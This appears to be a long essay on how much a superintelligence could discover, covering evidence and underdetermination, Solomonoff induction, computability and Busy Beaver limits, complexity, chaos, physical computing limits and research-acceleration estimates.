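After the story, Yudkowsky claims that in our own universe, a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". The first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. He argues that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that mathematicians invent the tools for such theories without the data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein used it.

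A short summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the much weaker claim that a huge team could get something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two. Even this is slightly too strong, because finding an acceleration requires three positions. If the frames are a tenth of a second apart and the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres, it fell 4.9 centimetres in the first interval and 14.7 in the second. The difference of 9.8 centimetres gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. But three frames give only one value for the acceleration, so a fourth is needed to check that it stays the same.

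A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to the larger claim in 2023, but conceded that two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could be enough to work out that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. Marks near its middle shift more than marks near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. But each further frame adds less, and the two-thousandth adds practically nothing.

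The trouble starts with Newton's law that all masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side speed up downwards and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence *against* the law. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple 1.3 nanometres, when one pixel of the video might cover a millimetre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

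Many other theories fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. The camera might be on a spaceship whose engines are running. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to assume an object outside the picture about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it. Even then, it couldn't tell whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance or with the cube, because the apple hardly changes its distance from the Earth's centre. Relativity predicts almost exactly the same fall as Newton's law, so the frames would give no reason to prefer relativity.

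The pictures of an apple and of grass in titotal's post were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong.

Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*, meaning that more than one theory fits the evidence. Because of it, a superintelligence could not *know* from three frames that relativity is true, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would consider the theory. His claim gets a little support from titotal's spaceship, because Einstein's path to general relativity began in 1907 with the thought that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that took the spaceship seriously would already have one of the theory's main ideas. It might also learn something about light from the shadows and reflections in a real photograph.

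A mind that considers enough theories will consider relativity before it sees any apples. The claim that it would consider relativity after seeing a few video frames of a falling apple is therefore interesting only if the frames would make relativity more likely than it was before.

### How much evidence it takes to choose a theory

If N theories are equally likely, finding the true one takes at least log₂ N bits of relevant evidence, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. On average, one bit rules out at most half of the remaining theories, so a thousand theories take about 10 bits and a million take about 20.

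Evidence helps us choose between theories only if they make different predictions about it. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, which seems far more than enough by the standard above, but most of those bits repeat what neighbouring pixels already show. As titotal points out, even a superb camera records no more than a cheap one if its lens cap is on.

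Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is under one theory than the other. Suppose a mind starts out thinking that relativity is a thousand times less likely than Newton's theory because it is more complicated. Both theories give practically the same predictions for a falling apple, so the multiplier is 1, and the odds stay at a thousand to one whether the mind sees three frames or three million. Ten separate observations that were each twice as likely under relativity would make the odds about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

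### The best possible predictor

Yudkowsky's standard for the efficient use of evidence is a method that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It treats every possible law as a computer program that predicts the data. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a 20-bit program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. The method averages all the programs' predictions by weight. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted it well.

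Solomonoff proved that this works remarkably well. Suppose the data are a series of zeros and ones, and measure each error as the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the true one. Added up over all predictions forever, the expected error is at most

(ln 2)/2 × the length in bits of the shortest program for the true law

or about 0.35 times that length. For a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total is at most about 347. Giving a 50% chance to something that the law makes certain is an error of 0.25. The method can therefore be expected to make at most about 1,400 errors that bad, even if it goes on predicting for a billion years.

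A few thousand bits of video may not be enough to find the laws of physics, because the program has to predict everything in the video, including the camera, the lighting and the speckles on the apple. If such a program takes a million bits, the limit on the total error rises to about 347,000. The theorem also covers only prediction. Two laws that always predict the same thing do equally well, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will ever settle on the true one.

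No one can build this ideal method, because it would have to run every possible program, including ones that never finish, and no procedure can identify all of those in advance. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of AI systems on the same idea of ideal inference, so that the standard doesn't depend on what people find difficult. Real minds can only approximate the ideal, and it isn't obvious how close they can get.

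In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can calculate the predictor's next output and produce the opposite. The predictor gets the resulting sequence wrong at every step, although the program that generates it is only slightly longer, and so only slightly more complex, than the predictor. Legg also showed that, beyond a certain level of complexity, mathematicians working from any fixed set of axioms can't prove that a particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, even if it can.

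Therefore, no simple method can learn everything. Speed alone doesn't help, since a faster copy of the same predictor makes the same mistakes sooner. To learn more kinds of pattern, a mind has to be more complex. The theorem also applies to a superintelligence, which would fail to predict some sequence too. But Legg constructs each sequence to make a particular predictor fail, and we have no reason to expect nature to behave that way. The known laws of physics are short, and a human brain is far more complex than they are. So his theorem is weak evidence that people will be unable to learn the remaining laws.

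### Evidence that nobody could use for half a century

Mercury's orbit shows what a better mind might have done with existing evidence. Mercury travels in an ellipse, and the point where it comes closest to the Sun slowly moves round, mostly because of the pull of the other planets. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, using records that went back to 1697, found that Newton's theory could not explain about 38 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43.

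Le Verrier had already attributed irregularities in the path of Uranus to an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 almost exactly where he had predicted. He likewise proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which people called Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would turn the ellipse by about 180 × 0.00000016 degrees in each orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 0.012 degrees, or 43 arcseconds. Hall had chosen the exponent to match the observed value. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion later ruled out his proposal.

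In November 1915 Einstein found that general relativity turns the ellipse in each orbit by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where the answer is in radians, G is the strength of gravity, M is the Sun's mass and c is the speed of light. The other two letters describe the orbit, with a for half its longest width and e for how stretched it is. Astronomers already knew all the values. The formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century, and Einstein had no number that he could adjust. An earlier version of his theory had given only 18.

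Relativity's match was much better evidence than Hall's because relativity had no adjustable number. Suppose the unexplained movement could have been anything up to 100 arcseconds, and astronomers knew it to within one. Hall's kind of law could have fitted any of those hundred values, so it gave each a chance of about 1%. Relativity predicted the right one, so the observation multiplied the odds of relativity over Hall's kind of law by about a hundred, which is between six and seven bits of evidence.

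The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was known for 56 years before anyone had a theory that could explain it. By 1868, Maxwell's equations for light and Riemann's geometry were in print, and Newton had long since shown with pendulums that different materials fall at the same rate. A much better mind might conceivably have combined these into general relativity around 1870. This is easier to believe in hindsight, because we know which of the many puzzles of the time was important. Irregularities in Uranus's orbit had led to the discovery of Neptune, so an astronomer in 1870 had good reason to explain Mercury's orbit by looking for another planet, Vulcan. Einstein may also have needed physics developed after 1870, though historians disagree about how much.

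Kelly writes that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He calls the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He may be right about particles, but Mercury is a counterexample to the general claim. Nobody knows how many similar cases are in the data scientists already have, but there could be many, because most data get much less attention than the planets did.

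### A number that nobody could have deduced

People could not have worked out other facts from the same evidence, however well they thought. By Newton's law, the Earth's pull on an apple depends on the gravitational constant, G, multiplied by the Earth's mass. If the Earth were twice as heavy and G were half as large, apples would fall and the Moon would orbit exactly as they do now. So even perfect records of both motions would not be enough to calculate the Earth's mass.

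In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the Earth's density using the pull between lead balls in a laboratory. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, and brought balls of about 160 kilograms close to them. He shut the apparatus in its own room, away from draughts, and watched through telescopes in the walls as the rod turned very slightly. He calculated that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water, and the modern figure is 5.51. Titotal uses the experiment to show that scientists often have to isolate one influence from all the others, which doesn't happen by chance in webcam footage.

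More than a century earlier, Newton had guessed that the Earth was five or six times as dense as water. It was a brilliant guess, but he had no way to know it was right. In the 1770s, a survey of how strongly a Scottish mountain pulls on a plumb line had suggested 4.5. Thinking harder about the falling apple would not have shown which figure was better.

A more capable mind could still have got by with fewer experiments. Suppose a thousand theories are equally likely and only one is true. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average. Someone who can always find an experiment for which half of the remaining theories predict success and half predict failure will need only about ten. Real experiments seldom divide theories so neatly, and some of their results are wrong. Finding such experiments is also difficult, because it means working out what hundreds of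 theories predict before running any. Extra intelligence would help most with this work. But if each experiment has only two possible results, even a perfect mind would need about ten.

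## Limits that would bind any mind

Any mind would need about ten experiments in such a case, so this limit is absolute. Logic, computation and physics set other absolute limits. A superintelligence couldn't escape them, but each rules out less than people often suppose.

### Questions that no procedure can settle

Turing's 1936 paper also led to the best-known limit in computing, which prevents anyone from building Solomonoff's ideal predictor. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a program called Oracle that could. Someone else could then write a program called Contrary that runs Oracle on Contrary's own code, then loops forever if Oracle predicts that Contrary will stop and stops if Oracle predicts an endless loop. Oracle is wrong either way, so a program like Oracle cannot exist.

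A version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from this. Suppose mathematicians had a list of true axioms from which they could prove, for every program, whether it stops. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached the one for the program in question. Turing ruled out such a procedure, so any list of true axioms that a computer can work from leaves some truths unproved. Gödel's second theorem identifies one of them. If the axioms cover basic arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction, mathematicians can't prove from those axioms that they never will.

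In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented an example that shows how soon these theorems start to matter. It uses all the Turing machines whose tables have n rows, called states, with each machine started on a blank tape. The nth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before it stops, leaving out the ones that run forever. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. If we knew the value for n, we could find out whether a given n-state machine ever stops by running it for that many steps, because a machine that was still going would never stop. So no single program can calculate all the values.

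In 1963 Radó called the fourth Busy Beaver value "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of it twenty years later, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. In 2024 an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved that the fifth value is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods worked for all but 13, which needed individual proofs.

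The sixth value is far larger. It is greater than a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, in which the number of twos is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even an earlier and much smaller lower bound had more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

Standard set theory, the axioms behind nearly all of mathematics, cannot settle the Busy Beaver values beyond some machine size. Programmers have designed a 215-state machine that searches through every proof in set theory and stops if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's second theorem nobody can prove that from set theory's own axioms. So nobody can prove the 215th value from them either. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records how quickly the number of states needed has fallen. Adam Yedidia and Scott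 Aaronson designed the first such machine in 2016, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was 432, and four improvements in October 2026 brought it down to 215. AI helped with several of them. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson says he asked a programmer to attempt an improvement, and the programmer managed it within days using AI agents. The fifth value has been proved, so the first value that set theory cannot settle lies somewhere from the 6th to the 215th. Aaronson has conjectured that it is the 20th or earlier.

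These theorems rule out a single list of axioms that answers every mathematical question, but they don't prevent anyone from answering a particular one. For example, one 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. The hypothesis now has a proof, so we know that this machine never stops, even though it has far more than 215 states.

Mathematicians can also add axioms. If they add the statement that set theory is consistent, they can prove more, but the larger list of axioms still leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. A superhuman mathematician could keep extending the list but would never complete it. It would also need some reason other than proof to trust each new axiom.

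Gödel's theorem does not seem to give people an advantage over machines. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it restricts machines but not people, because people can see the truth of a statement that a given machine cannot prove. But they can see this only if they know that the machine's axioms are consistent, and for complicated axioms they may have no way of knowing.

### Answers that are easy to check and hard to find

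A question may have an answer that takes too long to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone proposes a group, a computer can check its 44,850 pairs in an instant. But nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one.

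Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would lead to an efficient method for every problem in NP.

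Most experts believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, no NP-hard problem has an efficient method, and extra speed would help little in the worst cases. If a search through n items takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because each extra item doubles the work.

Whether P equals NP matters for science because computers can check formal proofs quickly. If P equalled NP and the method for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a computer could quickly find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one.

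As of early December 2026, nobody has proved that P and NP are different, although AI has settled several related questions. Most researchers had accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, grows exponentially. In October, OpenAI published a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, though still much too fast to count as efficient. In *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow teases his co-blogger Gasarch that three chapters of Gasarch's new textbook are already obsolete.

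In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson writes that this refutation lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95%. His confidence rose to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that algebraic versions of the two classes differ. He thinks a proof for P and NP themselves could come at any time. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

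### Finding the equations behind the data

Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) proved in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* that no efficient method can always work out a system's equations of motion from measurements, unless P equals NP. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, even if an approximate answer is good enough.

For example, suppose a camera photographs a spinning wheel once a second, and each picture shows the wheel a quarter-turn further round than the last. Between pictures, the wheel may have made a quarter of a turn, or one and a quarter, or two and a quarter, and taking more pictures at the same interval won't show which.

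Cubitt and colleagues consider the best data an experimenter could have, a complete record of how every starting state changes over a fixed time. For a complicated system, this record contains many rotations, and each could include any whole number of extra turns that the record doesn't show. The right equations must never give a negative probability, and whether a number of turns is allowed for one rotation can depend on the numbers chosen for the others. With 50 rotations and only two possibilities for each, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Their proof turns any puzzle of a known NP-hard type into a choice of this kind, so an efficient method for finding the equations would also solve all those puzzles.

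The result is too narrow to show that a superintelligence couldn't discover the laws of an unfamiliar system. The problem is hard because of the gaps between snapshots, so it should be easier for an experimenter who can take snapshots quickly enough. The theorem also assumes that any valid equations are possible, but Cubitt and colleagues point out that other considerations may narrow the choice in fundamental physics. They also give a method for systems with only a few moving parts, where a computer can try all the combinations.

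An NP-hard problem can also have many easy cases, because the label depends on the hardest ones. Finding the travelling salesman's shortest route is NP-hard. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003 through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. By May 2004 researchers had proved that none of them was shorter. They ruled out enormous numbers of routes at once, which took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

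Cubitt and colleagues say that the systems scientists encounter usually seem much easier than the worst case, and ask whether some principle of physics rules out the hard ones. Another possible explanation is that scientists mostly study systems they can make sense of. If so, there may be many natural systems whose equations nobody has found, and we can't tell how many would be just as hard for a better mind.

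### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even with the right equations, predictions start from measurements that are slightly wrong. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. If the measurements were ten times more accurate, the error would take about 3.3 doublings to return to its old size, so the forecast would stay useful for about 6.6 more days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add about 20 days. To add a year, they would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

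In this kind of chaos, better data always extend the forecast, though the precision required soon becomes unattainable. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be even harder to predict. Errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to the large systems, so each improvement in the data would add less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two and the third one, and the gains kept halving, all later improvements together would add only one more day. Weather forecasts would then have a fixed limit, which meteorologists have usually put at about two weeks.

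Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week figure, which they trace to a 1966 estimate from an early computer model. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make forecasts for dates in 2020. Because they already knew how the weather had turned out, they could adjust the starting conditions until the forecasts fitted it. The adjustments were no bigger than typical errors in such data, but they cut the average error at ten days by 86%. The forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

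Forecasts whose starting conditions were adjusted using only the first 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30, so the improvement didn't come simply from fitting the starting conditions to the weather being predicted. But nobody yet knows how to find these starting conditions without knowing the later weather. They also reduced a different AI model's error by at most 21%, much less than they reduced GraphCast's, so some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

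Another difficulty is that AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. It compares four versions of the model Pangu-Weather. Tiny errors grew slowly in the version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. They grew much faster in the one-hour version, whose forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. An AI model may therefore forecast well partly because it leaves out motions that exist in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim think these motions may have little effect on large weather systems. The true forecast horizon is still unknown, but two weeks no longer looks like a secure estimate.

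Scientists have also overestimated how much data weather forecasting needs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI models now do it with about 40 years. The apparent limit came largely from the assumption that forecasters would look for a past day that closely matched the present one. AI models learn from the records differently.

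Chaos prevents detailed predictions of the distant future, but we can still predict averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day three years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Chaos also doesn't stop us from understanding why the weather behaves as it does.

### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes might be impossible to predict quickly even from perfect measurements. If a single planet circles a star, we can use a formula to calculate its position after a million orbits without working through each one. A process is *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its outcome is to run it step by step.

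The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea. His best-known example starts with one black cell in the middle of a row of white cells. Each cell in the next row depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell takes the opposite colour to the left neighbour if the cell above or the right neighbour is black, and otherwise copies the left neighbour. The second row has three black cells together, and the third has two black, two white and one black. After hundreds of rows, much of the pattern looks random, although the rule fits in two sentences.

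Turing's theorem implies that some systems have no shortcut that answers every question about their future, but it is much harder to show that a particular process has none. One of the 13 difficult machines in the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver number takes more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps to settle into a repeating pattern. People proved this without running the machine that far, which would take a computer over 10²⁹ years at 10¹⁵ steps a second.

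In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram argues that the world is full of irreducible processes, but every such process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features we can predict without following every step. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Wolfram thinks science progresses by finding more of these pockets. If they never run out, Horgan is wrong that science must eventually have only details left to discover, unless the remaining pockets are all minor.

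The endless supply of pockets, which Wolfram calls a "fundamental fact", is a conjecture in the sense that matters for science, because nobody has proved that nature contains infinitely many *useful* pockets or that any mind could find them. A weaker version is easy to prove, because any process has endless trivial features that we can predict. For example, we know that after a billion steps, the number of steps will be even. Wolfram's claim is consistent with science going on forever, but it is weak evidence that science will.

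### A predictor inside the universe

Laplace's imaginary mind, which can calculate the whole future, has a problem that doesn't depend on chaos or computing power. In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), Wolpert studied devices that are part of the universe they make predictions about, such as a computer, a telescope with its astronomer or a whole civilisation. He assumed only that people can set up such a device to address a question and that it then gives a yes-or-no answer.

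Suppose two such devices exist and can be set up independently of each other. We ask the first whether the second will answer yes, and the second whether the first will answer no. If the first is right, their answers are the same, but if the second is right, their answers are different. They can't both be right, so the universe can contain at most one device that is right about everything. Even that device fails if we ask it whether its own answer will be no.

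The proof uses only logic, so new physics would not get around it. But the questions the devices cannot answer are about the devices themselves, so the theorem doesn't prevent a superintelligence from understanding cells, stars or the human brain. It would matter more if two superintelligences were each trying to predict the other's actions.

### What physics allows a computer to do

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Erasing a bit leaves one possible state where there were two. The second law of thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to go somewhere else, as heat. The minimum is

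energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt of power could pay for erasing about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. A colder computer needs less, and one that never erases anything could in principle avoid the cost.

The human brain is far from this limit. It uses about 20 watts and has perhaps 100 trillion connections. If each connection passes one signal a second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 70 million times Landauer's minimum. The comparison is crude, because passing a signal involves more than erasing one bit, but it suggests that physics allows far more thinking for the same energy.

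In 2000, Seth Lloyd of MIT calculated a limit on how fast any computer can run. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to a completely different one. The maximum number of changes per second is 4E/h, where E is the system's energy and h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), so a one-kilogram computer could make at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second. Nobody could build a computer that reached this limit, because all its matter would have to become energy, and it would resemble a nuclear explosion.

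Even that computer couldn't get far by trying every possibility. If it had been running since the Big Bang, it would have performed about 2.4 × 10⁶⁸ steps, enough to try every combination of about 227 yes-or-no choices. It could not have found the best Swedish route by checking them all, but ordinary computers using a good method proved which route was best within fourteen months. For problems like this, a good method matters more than any speed that physics allows, so much of what a superintelligence could add to science would presumably come from better methods.

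### Places and energies out of reach

Physics also limits what anyone can observe. If current theories are right, nothing inside a black hole can send a signal out. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is more than about 17 billion light years away. A superintelligence could only make informed guesses about such places.

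Physicists expect gravity to show quantum effects at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, but they may not need to reach those energies to test for the effects. Hossenfelder describes proposals that avoid the problem by changing an assumption behind it. If space has extra dimensions, for example, the effects might appear at much lower energies. Another possibility is that light of very high energy travels very slightly slower than other light. The difference could be less than one part in 10¹⁸, but over ten billion years it could delay a burst of gamma rays by about a quarter of a second, which a telescope can measure. Astronomers have looked for such delays and found none, which rules out the simplest version of the idea and provides evidence about these energies without an accelerator that can reach them.

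The limits in this section mean that no mind could prove every truth, predict every event or observe every place. But they are hardly any evidence of how close human science is to the most that any mind could know. The brain's use of energy suggests that minds could be much more capable than ours, and most of the other limits would be the same if people had discovered nothing since Newton. Experts who tried to say how close a limit was have sometimes placed it much too near, as Brady did with the fifth Busy Beaver value.

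## How much remains to be discovered, and what would slow a superhuman search

The absolute limits leave plenty of room for a more capable mind, so what it could add to science depends on how much is left to find and how fast anyone could find it. The possible discoveries are of two kinds: unknown fundamental laws, and everything that the known laws allow but nobody has found or made, such as new medicines, materials and machines.

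### Laws that nobody knows yet

Physicists know their list of laws is incomplete, because general relativity and quantum theory are inconsistent with each other. In general relativity, matter bends space and time by an amount that depends on where the matter is. In quantum theory, a particle may have no definite position. Physicists can usually work with just one of the theories, since gravity hardly affects single particles and planets hardly show quantum effects. They would need both to describe the centre of a black hole or the start of the Big Bang, but combining the equations in the usual way gives infinite answers.

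Dark matter is another sign that our knowledge of physics is incomplete. In the solar system, a planet four times as far from the Sun as another moves half as fast. Stars in the outer parts of a galaxy should also move more slowly the farther out they are, because most of the visible matter is near the centre. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and Kent Ford found that their speeds hardly fall at all. By Newton's law, a star four times as far out as another and moving just as fast needs about four times as much mass inside its orbit, and telescopes don't show nearly enough. Most physicists conclude that the universe contains about five times as much invisible matter as ordinary matter, but nobody has identified it. A few think the law of gravity needs changing instead. Astronomers faced the same choice when Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits. They explained Uranus's orbit by finding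 an unseen planet, Neptune, but Mercury's required a new law of gravity, general relativity.

Nobody can tell from these puzzles how many laws are missing. One new theory might solve both, or each solution might expose further problems.

New laws might also make little practical difference. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know all the laws that matter for everyday objects. According to quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model, any unknown particle that noticeably affected atoms would also appear when ordinary particles collide, so accelerators would have produced it by now. Physicists in 1900 could not have made this argument, because they had no theory connecting forces with the particles produced in collisions. Carroll's argument depends on quantum field theory being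 right at everyday energies, where it has passed extremely precise tests. If he is right, a theory of quantum gravity would be a major discovery but might change very little in medicine or engineering.

### The number of things that known laws allow

A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. A chain of 100 units can therefore have 20¹⁰⁰ different sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the limit of physics since the Big Bang, would have listed fewer than one in 10⁶¹ of the sequences.

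A huge number of possibilities doesn't guarantee many valuable discoveries, though. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, for ones that stick to ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They found four unrelated kinds and estimated that roughly one random protein in 10¹¹ sticks to ATP. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ sequences of that length, so some 10⁹³ of them should work, but a chemist who has a few good ones has little use for the rest.

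In *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?* (2008), David Dryden, Andrew Thomson and John White point out that many amino acids can stand in for one another without changing what a protein does, so there are far fewer kinds of protein than sequences. They think evolution may well have tried all the kinds that do anything useful. This is probably too strong, because biochemists have designed proteins with shapes that no known natural protein has. But estimates of how much is left to discover do depend heavily on what one counts as different.

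Valuable discoveries can also be hard to find. Evolution can improve a protein one step at a time because sequences that differ by a single amino acid usually behave alike, so a good protein often has a slightly better one nearby. If a useful sequence has no useful neighbours, small improvements won't lead a searcher to it, and the searcher must either get lucky or calculate from theory what the sequence will do. I expect a better mind to help most with such calculations, since a faster search would still cover almost none of the possible sequences.

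### How close technology is to its physical ceilings

We can also estimate what is left to discover by comparing today's technology with the best that physics allows. In some cases the gap is small. Good commercial solar panels turn about a quarter of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Physicists calculate that even an ideal panel with infinitely many layers, under concentrated light, could convert only about 87%. So no solar panel will ever be more than about three and a half times as efficient as these.

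Fuels have much more room to improve. A kilogram of petrol releases about 4.6 × 10⁷ joules when it burns. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, nearly two million times as much, but still less than a thousandth of the 9 × 10¹⁶ joules that a kilogram of matter contains. Spacecraft are also far from their limit, the speed of light. The fastest so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 192 kilometres a second as it fell past the Sun, and light is more than 1,500 times faster. Computers likewise use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires.

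People may never get near some of these ceilings. Matter turns entirely into energy when it meets antimatter, for example, but making the antimatter takes at least as much energy as it later gives back. But each ceiling applies to only one kind of improvement. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Gains in efficiency alone could not have lowered the price that much.

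### Whether useful discoveries will run out

The economist Robin Hanson expects our descendants to eventually find most of the useful innovations. In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), he imagines a distant future in which they know nearly everything worth knowing and rarely discover anything important.

The arithmetic of compound growth supports him. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to provide as much value as a million of today's world economies. Better designs can get more value out of the same atoms, but surely not that much more. Growth has to slow long before then, and because living standards rise mainly through better technology, useful improvements must eventually become smaller or rarer.

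Hanson's argument covers only discoveries that make people better off. Mathematicians could go on proving theorems long after new knowledge had stopped raising anyone's standard of living. His view is also less gloomy than Horgan's, because useful innovation could continue for thousands of years at today's pace. But a superhuman search would reach the end sooner. If progress were ten times as fast, 10,000 years' worth would take 1,000.

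### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a tenfold acceleration, or more, is likely once AI can do the work of human researchers. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. When they wrote, the number of AI systems of a given ability that the same chips could run was growing about tenfold a year as software became more efficient, and the supply of chips for running them was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these gave 25-fold growth a year in AI research effort, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

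AI's initial share of research matters little because its research effort is growing so much faster than people's. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people, and its effort grew 25-fold a year, it would catch up in just over two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for discoveries getting harder as technology advances, which economists call "fishing out", and for researchers duplicating one another's work, or "stepping on toes". They calculate that, with both effects, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress as a century would at the present rate.

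The formula of Bloom and colleagues gives a similar answer and makes it easier to see why. If b is 3 and technology improves by 1.5% a year, research effort would grow nearly 90-fold over an ordinary century, and the total would equal about 1,900 years of research at today's level. Doing that much research in ten years would require effort to average 190 times today's level. If effort grew from today's level at a constant rate, it would need to slightly more than double each year and would end up about 1,400 times higher.

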